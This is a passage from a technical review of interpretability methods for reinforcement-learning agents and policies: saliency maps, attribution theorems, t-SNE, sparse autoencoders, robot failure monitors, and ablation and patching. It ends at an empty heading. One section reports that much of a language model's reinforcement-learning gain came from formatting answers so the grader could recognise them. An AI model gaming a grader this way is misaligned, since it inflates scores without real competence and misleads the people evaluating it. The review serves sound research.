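The edits damaged the predicted ability and little else, which is much stronger evidence for the interpretation than a plausible saliency map. But the interpretation was incomplete. When buzzsaws were made invisible to the original agent, they caused it to fail on 32.2% of levels. The edited agent failed because of buzzsaws less often than that, so it must have had some other way to detect them.

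The team also proposed a "diversity hypothesis", that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training situations are varied enough. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged what share of the features were interpretable. The average share, across both researchers and two agents at each size, was 20% with 100 levels and 84% with 100,000. The agents' success rate on new levels rose from about 63% to over 99%. The judgements were subjective and not fully blind, and the researchers stopped collecting them once the trend looked clear. The team described the hypothesis as highly unproven.

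Varied levels are probably not enough to make such features trustworthy, since Langosco and colleagues found no clear response to the coin in the value estimate they examined, even with varied levels. The 2020 team had anticipated this difficulty. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so a network could add 1% to its value estimate for each, or add 3% for coins and subtract 1% for walls. The estimate would be much the same either way, but the attributions would look very different.

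### Forty-six claims and three experiments

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers used saliency maps as evidence. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, all from 11 of the papers. In every claim, researchers treated the bright regions as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only 3 claims had further experimental support. For one, this was more saliency maps from repeated runs. For the other two, researchers changed the game, such as by adding an extra pellet next to Ms. Pac-Man's usual route, which the agent failed to collect.

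Some of the claims would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. The list also includes the claim, made without a supporting experiment, that the Pong agent ignored the ball.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what they change. A distortion, such as blurring a patch, changes pixels but not the state of the game. A semantics-preserving intervention, such as reflecting the screen across a line of symmetry, changes the state but preserves the concept of interest. A "fat-hand" intervention, such as teleporting the player, also changes the concept and so may alter more than the experimenter intended. Most saliency methods use distortions, which produce images the game could never generate. Testing claims about tunnels or enemies requires changing the game itself, so Atrey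 and colleagues used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the state directly.

In Breakout, agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind them. The tunnel is bright on saliency maps, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright region should follow the tunnel when the bricks shift sideways. But it became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern. This is evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel, though it might still aim at tunnels in the usual place.

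In saliency maps for the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player. The agent might have been using the score to track its place in a memorised route. To test this, Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, randomised it, fixed it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes reduced the agent's reward, often because it died early, but the score stayed about as bright as before. For object masking, changes in reward correlated only weakly with changes in saliency, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but only the fixed score has a published p-value above 0.05, so the other three are significant at that level.

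This result partly supports the saliency map, which marked the score as important, because changing the score made the agent perform worse. But the map couldn't show how the agent used the score or which changes would harm its performance most.

In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, enemies near the player seemed brighter, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, blur-based saliency correlated weakly with distance for all five enemies, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the experimenters moved the enemies, only one enemy still had a statistically significant correlation, of −0.13. With object masking, the correlations after the enemies were moved were all between −0.07 and 0.04. Something other than distance probably produced most of the original pattern.

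The Breakout and enemy studies measure changes in saliency, not in what the agent does. They show that the maps don't consistently track these concepts, but an agent might still aim at a moved tunnel or dodge a nearby enemy. To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a template:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For the Pong agent, X would be its own paddle, R a fixed sequence of moves, and B the kill shot. A researcher could test the claim by deflecting the ball in mid-flight. If the claim is correct, the agent should make the same moves and miss, so an adjustment would refute it.

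Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for establishing explanations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) also describes saliency as insufficient for explaining agents, but cites Atrey and colleagues for this, so its conclusion isn't independent evidence.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

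If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network's weights become random. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers by randomising the layers one after another, starting with the output layer. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels. Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps however many layers they randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

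Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the integrated gradients attributions, but the outline of the bird in the original photograph remained visible. A person who looked only at the attribution map could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran the weight test on DQN agents for four games. Most of the five methods passed, but the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues depended little on the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the action. When Huber and colleagues kept the blur but measured only the chosen action's score, the maps became much more sensitive to that layer, so the problem was the formula that combines all the actions.

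*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these sanity checks depend on the images. With a single object on a plain background, almost any map will highlight the object. When each image contained several objects and the task depended on only one of them, guided backpropagation passed too. A failed test may therefore be due to easy images or to a bad method. Passing is weak evidence that a method works, because a map can depend on the model's weights and still be wrong about what they do.

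### Impossibility results and replies

SHAP, a popular family of Shapley methods, and integrated gradients are both complete, which means their attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over a baseline. They are also linear, so when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's credit depends only on its own function. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for sufficiently flexible models, including typical neural networks, no complete and linear method is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds to small changes in a feature from its current value.

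Suppose the only feature is the ball's height, x, with a current value of 0.5 and a baseline of 0. One network's score for moving up equals x. A second network's score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.25, then falls to 0.5 at x = 0.5. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 for the ball's height in both networks, but a small increase in x raises the first score and lowers the second. A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature will increase the output. A zero attribution also doesn't mean that the feature has no effect.

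The plain gradient does distinguish these networks, with slopes of 1 and −2, but only for tiny changes in the input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know, then querying the model repeatedly. For an agent in a simulator, that could mean placing the ball at twenty heights and recording the action probabilities each time. This takes little computation and directly measures how the probabilities change with the ball's height.

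The theorem concerns the worst case over a large class of models, so it doesn't show that attributions are wrong for most trained agents. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, though these involved tables and images, not agents. Shapley values still divide a difference between two outputs according to stated rules, which may be what a researcher wants, but it is a mistake to treat them as a prediction of what will happen when something changes.

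*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attribution fails even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features, but that assigning credit to groups of features can work. In Pong, a group attribution could accurately credit the ball and the opponent's paddle together without showing which of them the agent follows.

Another response is to change the network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated set of interventions and the model's training covered the altered inputs those interventions produce. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe only tiny changes, and most perturbations fail the second. A model trained on partly masked inputs has already encountered the masks that represent missing information. Researchers could train an Atari agent with patches of its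 screen hidden, but it might then learn a different policy from the one they set out to explain.

### Benchmarks for agents

Huber and colleagues also tested whether maps identify the pixels that matter to an agent. They covered the whole screen with either black or random noise, uncovered 84 pixels at a time in the order the map ranked them, and recorded how quickly the agent's output recovered. The table shows their results for Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better. Q and the advantage are for the chosen action.

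| Output and cover | Black patches | Blur | SARFA | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Q, noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.22 |

SARFA is designed to isolate what is specific to the chosen action. When the test covered parts of the frame in black, SARFA scored best on the advantage, and a method that uses black patches scored best on Q. When the test used noise instead, a random map beat both. The ranking largely depended on whether the map and the test used the same kind of cover. When Huber and colleagues switched the patches to grey and had SARFA use noise, both methods did well on the noise test but fell to about the level of a random map on the black one. A good score on the black test may therefore mean only that the agent is sensitive to black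 rectangles. The scores also varied widely between frames.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual test as removing the features an explanation marks as critical and measuring how much the agent's performance drops, which requires choosing what to replace them with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness. One checks whether the attributions add up to the change in output, so every complete method passes by definition.

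*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores explanations by how well they predict behaviour. The benchmark uses three agents in Crafter, an open-world game. One agent's rewards favour diamonds, another's favour a large inventory, and the third's penalise attacks on monsters. A language model reads an explanation of an agent and predicts what the agent will do in a new situation. These scores should be compared with the language model's predictions without the explanation, since it could predict many of the actions from general knowledge of games. The benchmark treats SHAP attributions as useful but possibly noisy. The proposed method verifies explanations only with tools that query the agent directly, for example by editing the game state.

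A recent test on language models supports that caution. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 features of hidden activations with the effects of changing those features. For a linear model, the scores correlated at 0.26 with the size of the effects and −0.05 with their direction. The weights of a simple linear probe correlated at 0.41 with direction. SHAP might help a researcher decide which hidden features to change first, but in this test it did not indicate which way the output would move.

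## Clusters, activation statistics and sparse features

Researchers must choose a property to look for before they train a probe, and usually an output to explain before they draw a saliency map. Other methods start from the activations alone. Researchers group similar states, compute summary statistics or look for recurring patterns, and only then interpret the results. They may find something nobody thought to look for, but they then need to test their interpretation separately.

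### Maps of activation space

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published probably the best-known picture of an agent's internals in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). They let a DQN agent play Space Invaders for two hours and recorded the activations of its last hidden layer. They then used the t-SNE algorithm to place each game state on a flat map and coloured the points by the agent's value estimates.

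States that looked alike tended to be close together on the map, but so did some that looked different and had similar values. The researchers explained one such group by noting that the bunkers matter little near the end of a level. They also found that both full and nearly cleared screens had high values, because clearing a screen brings a new one full of enemies. States from 30 minutes of human play overlapped with the agent's on the map. The researchers took this as a sign that the representation also works for play unlike the agent's own.

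To see how much such a map can show, it helps to know how t-SNE works. For two states with activations h_i and h_j, it first measures how likely j is to be a neighbour of i:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖h_i − h_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

The width σ_i adapts so that every point has roughly the same number of neighbours. The algorithm combines p(j|i) and p(i|j) into one number, p_ij, scaled so that all pairs sum to 1. It defines a similar quantity for the positions y on the map:

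q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

It then moves the points to minimise the sum of p_ij × ln(p_ij / q_ij) over all pairs. If two states are close neighbours (p = 0.1) but the map separates them (q = 0.01), the pair adds 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23 to the sum. If two distant states (p = 0.01) are placed close together (q = 0.1), the pair adds −0.02. This second mistake raises the sum only indirectly, by leaving less similarity for the other pairs.

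A t-SNE map tends to keep close neighbours together, but the sizes of clusters and the distances between them mean little. The layout is also unstable. *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal, 2024) mapped nearly 25,000 states from CoinRun. Halving the number of states or changing the random seed rearranged the map. States that the paper's own grouping put together also scattered into many small clusters.

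The smooth colours of the DQN map are weak evidence of learning. DQN's action values are weighted sums of the activations in its last layer, so states with nearly identical activations must have similar values, whatever the network has learned. Groups of different-looking states are more informative, but the paper illustrates them with only a few chosen screens.

An untrained network can also produce an orderly map. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues, 2021) examines policies that control a simulated robot arm as it picks up an object. Some policies received camera images, and others received short codes from a separate network already trained to compress those images. The paper plots the policies' activations using principal component analysis, which projects data onto the directions in which it varies most. In trained policies of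 both kinds, states with similar rewards lay close together. An untrained policy that received codes showed much the same structure with each of four methods of setting its random weights, but an untrained policy that received images did not. Training therefore seems to have created the structure in the image policies, while the structure in the other policies came from their inputs.

Some researchers did follow up the DQN map, though Le regretted in the thesis that none had. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) replaced visual inspection with automatic clustering. They recorded 120,000 states from each of three Atari games and described each state by its two t-SNE coordinates and its value estimate. They sorted the states into 15 to 25 clusters with a method that also uses the states just before and after each one. They treated moves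 between clusters as the agent's "skills", built a simplified model of play, and reported that it matched the policy well. Part of this match comes from the method, because it already uses value estimates and time to form the clusters. Consecutive Atari frames also look nearly identical, so even if the clusters were made from raw images, play would probably stay in one cluster for many steps.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether agents group states by meaning or only by appearance. They chose four Procgen games, whose levels vary in layout and background. They added a module to a PPO agent to map its activations to two dimensions and assign each state to one of eight clusters. In Ninja, a platform game, one cluster contained states where the agent was about to jump to a higher ledge, and another contained states where it moved to the right-hand edge and touched a mushroom. Fifteen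 people watched clips from the clusters and rated three statements about them, including one that each cluster showed a consistent skill. Average ratings ranged from 4.10 to 4.50 out of 5.

These results don't show that ordinary agents form such groups by themselves. The module trains together with the agent and makes its activations cluster more tightly, and the t-SNE map of a plain PPO agent showed no clear clusters. The ratings cover only the module's clusters, so they can't show whether clusters of raw images would have been rated lower.

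The clusters still helped the researchers form hypotheses. In one Ninja episode, the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time while its state stayed in the "touch the mushroom" cluster. There was a wall on the right but no mushroom, so the researchers concluded that the agent relied on the wall. The CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues studied had a similar fault. Their value estimates responded to the wall and not to the coin.

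*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that research on deep reinforcement learning often includes t-SNE plots, which give readers a picture of an agent's internals. But each plot covers a single agent, and it is unclear how to put several agents on one map when their hidden units don't correspond. The paper instead maps the contents of the console's memory. This lets readers compare the situations that different agents reach, but it doesn't show how the agents represent those situations.

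### Effective rank and dormant units

A single number is easier to compare across agents than a map, and researchers can plot it over the course of training. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a layer's activations occupy. To calculate it, we record the activations for many observations and put them in a matrix with one row per observation and one column per unit. The matrix's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how far the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. A common definition in reinforcement learning is the smallest k for which:

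(σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99

Here d is the number of singular values. Suppose a layer with five units has singular values of 60, 30, 9, 0.6 and 0.4. The first three add up to 99 of the total 100, so the effective rank is 3. If further training changes the values to 95, 4.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the first two add up to 99.2 and the effective rank falls to 2. The ordinary rank is 5 in both cases, because every singular value is above zero. With a threshold of 90%, the original layer would have an effective rank of 2. Another definition, based on entropy, gives 2.6 for the same layer, so readers need to know the definition to interpret a reported figure.

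The share of dormant units measures how much of a layer is nearly silent. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives each unit a score, which is its average absolute activation divided by the average for its layer:

s_i = mean of |h_i| / (mean of |h_k| over all units k in the layer)

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. If four units have average activations of 2, 1, 0.98 and 0.02, the layer's average is 1, so the scores are the same four numbers. With τ = 0.025, only the last unit is dormant. In experiments on Atari games with five seeds, the share of dormant units in DQN agents rose steadily during training. The paper concludes that these agents don't use their networks' full capacity, and that the problem gets worse over time.

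These numbers became common because researchers found that networks can become worse at learning new things after long training, a problem called loss of plasticity. It is especially troublesome in reinforcement learning because the network has to keep learning. An agent's data change as its policy improves, and the targets for its value estimates change along with the estimates, whereas an image classifier usually trains on fixed labels. A flat reward curve can't distinguish loss of plasticity from other faults, such as poor exploration. A falling rank or a growing share of dormant units offered a possible sign of it.

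Researchers can also calculate both statistics for almost any network, without labels or access to the true state of the game. Papers on loss of plasticity now routinely plot them beside reward curves. Reinforcement learning papers therefore do include some measurements of networks' internals, but they seldom report what the activations represent.

We can't learn what a network encodes about the game from the rank of its activations or from its dormancy scores. If we shuffled the rows of the activation matrix, so that each observation received another observation's activations, the activations would no longer carry reliable information about the game. But the singular values, which determine the rank, and the dormancy scores would be exactly the same. Likewise, a network that encodes the ball's height and one that encodes the opponent's paddle could have equal ranks.

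A low rank isn't necessarily a fault. An Atari policy with only four actions may need just a few directions to play well, but the same rank could limit an agent that still has a lot to learn. Researchers have to train the network on something new to find out whether it does.

### Which properties go with transfer

Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on a large scale. They trained DQN agents to reach a goal in a 15 by 15 maze, froze the layers that produce the representation, and trained a new value network on top of them for each of 173 goal positions. They used 30 agent designs, which differed in their activation functions and auxiliary tasks (extra predictions that an agent learns to make during training). Five runs of each design produced 150 representations, for a total of 25,950 combinations of representation and goal.

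They measured six properties of each representation:

| Property | When it is high |
|---|---|
| Complexity reduction | States with different values have clearly different activations, so a simple value function is enough |
| Dynamics awareness | A state's activations are closer to those of the next state than to those of a random state |
| Diversity | States with similar values can still have different activations |
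| Orthogonality | The activations for different states point in unrelated directions |
| Sparsity | Most units are inactive in any given state |
| Non-interference | Learning in some states does little damage to value estimates in others |

For example, if a state's activations are on average 2 units from the next state's and 10 units from a random state's, dynamics awareness is (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8.

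The representations that transferred best had high complexity reduction, medium to high dynamics awareness and diversity, and medium orthogonality and sparsity. Some agents used an activation function that turns each number into 20 bins, only a few of which are active at once. These agents transferred well to nearly all goals, and all of them had higher complexity reduction and diversity than any agent with the standard function, which sets negative sums to zero. But more of a property was not always better. The best of the agents with bins had some of that group's lowest values for complexity reduction, diversity and sparsity.

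Agents with the standard function often did very well on goals similar to the original one, but many did worse than agents that learned from scratch when the goals were dissimilar. All of these agents had solved the original maze, so solving it didn't show which representations would be useful elsewhere.

The properties explain only part of the difference. Standard agents with similar values for a property could transfer very differently, and sparsity showed no clear relationship with their performance. The sparsity measure also counts units that never respond, so a high value can reflect either selective units or dead ones. The researchers didn't vary one property while holding the others fixed, so they can't say which property caused better transfer.

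They repeated the analysis with Rainbow agents on three Atari games. After 200 million frames on a game's default mode, the frozen representation generally helped the agent learn other modes, while a random one generally prevented learning. Training had greatly increased complexity reduction, as in the maze. These results make the measures more credible outside a small gridworld, although three games are too few to establish a general rule. The six properties may predict whether a representation will be useful, but they don't show what it contains.

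### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find the content without choosing it in advance. A network may represent more quantities than a layer has units, in which case each unit responds to a mixture of them. A sparse autoencoder looks for a larger set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector x from a few of them:

f = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = c + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + f_m u_m

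ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, u₁ to u_m are the feature directions, each of length 1, and f₁ to f_m are the strengths with which they are active. The constants b and c, the matrix W and the directions are all learned from recorded activations. Training minimises:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so that most features stay at zero. Suppose a layer has two units with activations (3, 4), and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions rebuild the vector exactly, and so does a strength of 5 on the third. With λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

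This objective does not require features to be meaningful. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. This can mislead, because the strongest examples may not be typical. A better test is to fix the name and measure how well it fits new data. Suppose a feature is active in 50 frames, and in 46 of them the robot's gripper is about to close. The name "gripper about to close" then has a precision of 46/50 = 92%. If the gripper is about to close in 200 frames in total, the name's recall is 46/200 = 23%. Even high precision shows only that the feature accompanies an event, so researchers also change the feature's strength and observe whether the behaviour changes as they would expect from the name.

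### A game with two hidden rules

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, chose a game in which they knew what a successful agent would have to work out. The agent sorts nine objects into four buckets under one of two hidden rules. Each rule assigns every shape to a bucket, and no shape has the same bucket under both, so one accepted or rejected move shows which rule applies. The trained agent typically tried one rule first and switched to the other if the game rejected its move.

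The researchers looked for features that matched the shape or bucket the agent chose, and grouped all features with a precision of at least 80% for the same concept. On average, a shape's group was active in 78.5% of the decisions that involved the shape, and 72.2% of its activity was correct. A bucket's group was active in every relevant decision, but only 51.3% of its activity was correct. A group can be less precise than each of its features because different features make different mistakes.

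Some individual features had a clear role in the agent's strategy. One was active when the agent began an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1. This move succeeded about half the time, as expected for a first guess between two rules.

Two design choices limit what this shows. First, Tan and colleagues added a third term to the training objective that rewards the autoencoder for predicting the agent's action scores, so features that match the chosen bucket are partly a product of the method. Second, the concepts they measured are parts of the agent's move, not the hidden rule. They acknowledge that the two rules are closely related, that their evidence from episodes is qualitative, and that grouping features can hide redundancy.

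### What reinforcement learning changes in a language model

Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to compare a network before and after training, provided the features stay the same. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, as it learned to solve mathematics problems. They trained one autoencoder per layer on combined activations from the original model and its later versions, then measured how each feature's average strength changed across 13 checkpoints.

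The changes were gradual and concentrated in roughly ten features. The largest change in a feature's average strength was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, near the output. Features that became stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the starts of new steps, while those that became weaker responded to the objects and units in a problem.

Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the original model's activations. Strict accuracy requires a correct answer in the required format:

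| Model | Strict accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Original with features added | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Accuracy changed much less when format was ignored, so most of the early gain in the task score came from putting answers in a format the grader could recognise. According to the paper's abstract, adding the features recovers around 80% of the gain, but the strict accuracies in the table imply more than 100%.

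Researchers could have discovered the formatting effect without looking inside the model, by grading the answers in both ways. Using the autoencoder, Du and colleagues also found that a few features near the output are enough to reproduce the effect. The names of those features are less certain, because they trained the autoencoder on activations from the end of the prompt but interpreted its features on the text generated afterwards, where it may fit less well.

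Longer reinforcement learning had a larger effect. After another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The model needed a particular set of features for arithmetic, since removing them substantially reduced its accuracy. Adding them to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain, so they don't turn on reasoning by themselves.

A further test on a related model used 29 problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts, which suggests that training made solutions the model could already produce more likely. But the problems a small model solves after training are probably those it was already close to solving. Results from models of this size may not hold for much larger models that train for far longer.

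### Robot policies and failure detection

Robot policies are a harder test of feature names because objects and starting positions vary between attempts. The main examples are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands. Two widely studied models, OpenVLA and π0.5, learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, so results on them show what the method can do with a policy network but not what reinforcement learning produces.

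The main criticism of features in these models is that most of them are memorised. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swann and colleagues found most features were active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. At most one in ten features counted as general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200 did. If a feature responds only to a few recordings, a general name for it is wrong, even if the name fits the examples a person looked at.

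Ahmed and colleagues reply that this result depends on the procedure. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens in a frame before training their autoencoder, and had a person name the features. Ahmed and colleagues kept the tokens separate and set their list of concepts in advance. They assigned names by a fixed rule and kept a name only if its precision was at least 90% on new episodes. For OpenVLA, the new episodes included unfamiliar starting positions and a task not used in the analysis.

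Some names for situations and some for upcoming movements passed this test. No names were valid under the same rule for OpenVLA's individual neurons, random directions or an untrained copy of the model. Two autoencoders with different random starts shared 81 to 83% of their named features. When the researchers fixed a named feature at a high strength, OpenVLA's arm moved in the way the feature was named for in 12 of 14 movement concepts.

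This reply shows that general features exist, but it doesn't refute the claim that most features are memorised. An autoencoder with thousands of features could have a reliable one for every concept on the list even if most of the others were each tied to only a few episodes. The reliable features may be enough for someone who wants to monitor particular concepts.

Ahmed and colleagues used named features to detect failures. Their monitor tracks whether each feature is active, how much of the time it has been active recently and how often it switches on and off. It raises an alarm when a weighted sum of these numbers stays high. They compared it with a monitor that used all the activations directly. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance. False alarms are in brackets.

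| Policy and task | All activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| π0.5, real robot with stove | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
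| π0.5, real robot with cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

Overall, the named features detected failures about as well as the full activations. In the π0.5 simulation they also gave earlier warnings, a median of 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the full activations. On the real robot, the results were too uncertain to show that either monitor was better than chance. The researchers attribute this to the recordings, because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of its frames showed the failure.

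Because the features have names, an alarm can come with an explanation, such as that the feature for closing the gripper became active while the one for being near the bowl was still inactive. However, the features are currently much better at detecting a failure than at identifying its type. The explanations gave the right category for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about a third of the π0.5 failures in simulation, and 3 of the 8 failures on the real stove task that the researchers could score. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the wrong categories to a list of concepts that doesn't distinguish enough stages of a task.

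### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder whose features are accurately named may still leave out something the policy needs. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction while the robot policy ran in simulation. Variance explained is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures.

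| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Success, original | Success, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action part, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

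At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance, yet the robot never succeeded. Variance explained gives most weight to whatever varies most, which may not be what the policy uses. The Pong world models had a similar weakness, since a model can predict nearly all of the screen and still fail to predict the ball.

Jin and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA is fragile because it chooses each action as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. A small error can change a token, and the errors build up as the robot moves. Failed attempts typically ended with the arm almost motionless, so the camera image stopped changing and the policy stayed stuck. The π0.5 model, which produces continuous movements, tolerated larger errors.

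Their response is to judge an autoencoder by the policy's success rate as well as by variance explained. They also edit features in a way that leaves the missing part of the activations in place. If z is the original set of feature strengths and z′ the edited set, they add only the difference between the two reconstructions to the activations h:

h′ = h + x̂(z′) − x̂(z)

With no edit, z′ equals z and the policy runs exactly as before. This avoids damage from a poor reconstruction, but it doesn't show what the autoencoder missed. Jin and colleagues add that the meaning of individual features remains unclear and that many may represent movements common to several tasks.

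The problem also affects how far to trust a list of named features. Ahmed and colleagues took their OpenVLA features from layer 20, between two layers where the reconstructions by Jin and colleagues failed almost completely. Ahmed and colleagues trained a different autoencoder, which may have captured more of what the policy needs. A feature's name can also be precise even if the reconstruction is incomplete. But if no named feature changes before a failure, the cause may lie in the part of the activations that the autoencoder left out.

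## Interventions that test what the agent uses

A hidden unit can encode whether the corridor agent holds the key but have no effect on the agent's moves. A probe can still decode the information from that unit, and a sparse autoencoder could help researchers label the unit accurately. To find out whether the agent uses the information, researchers change the activations that carry it and observe what the agent does.

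An agent uses information X in a layer if editing that layer's activations to represent a different value of X changes its actions in the way the interpretation predicts. The prediction is essential because almost any large edit to a network changes the agent's actions somehow. If a unit represents that the corridor agent holds the key, switching the unit off should make the agent walk left, towards where the key usually is. If the agent starts moving at random instead, the unit affects its actions but the interpretation is wrong or incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for claims about networks' internals to be falsifiable, and stating the prediction before making the edit is one way to make them so.

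### Ablation, patching and steering

Suppose a hidden unit k is 1 when the corridor agent holds the key and 0 when it doesn't. In cell 3, the score for moving right minus the score for moving left is 4k − 2, so the probability of moving right is σ(4k − 2). This is 0.88 with the key and 0.12 without it.

In an ablation, the researcher removes the activity of chosen units by holding them at a fixed value, lets the later layers compute from the altered activations, and compares the agent's behaviour with that of the intact network. The result depends on the value chosen. Setting k to 0 lowers the probability of moving right to 0.12, but 0 means "no key" in this network, so the edit supplies false information instead of removing information. On the agent's usual route, k averages 7/9 (about 0.78), and holding it at that average gives a probability of 0.75.

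An ablated agent may also fail because the edit damaged the network generally. To check, researchers ablate the same number of other units in the same layer, preferably units that are about as active. They can also test whether the agent keeps unrelated abilities. For example, the CoinRun agent without its buzzsaw feature still avoided enemies.

Patching copies activations from another run:

1. Choose two situations that differ only in X, such as cell 3 with and without the key.
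2. Run the network on the situation without the key and save the chosen activations.
3. Run it on the situation with the key, but overwrite those activations with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the action probabilities move towards those of the run without the key.

Patching k moves the probability from 0.88 to 0.12, which is the full difference. If patching another unit moved it to 0.50, the edit would produce (0.88 − 0.50)/(0.88 − 0.12) = 50% of the difference. As a control, the researcher copies the same units from a run where X is unchanged but something else differs. If the action changes just as much, either the units carry information besides X or mixing two runs has disrupted the network.

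Steering adds a direction v to the activations h:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. The direction v often comes from a probe's weights, or from the average activations when X is true minus the average when it is false. If v points along k, then α = −0.5 lowers the probability of moving right to 0.50, and α = −1 lowers it to 0.12. Adding several random directions of the same length as a control shows how much of the effect comes from the size of the push alone.

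### Plans in a Sokoban agent

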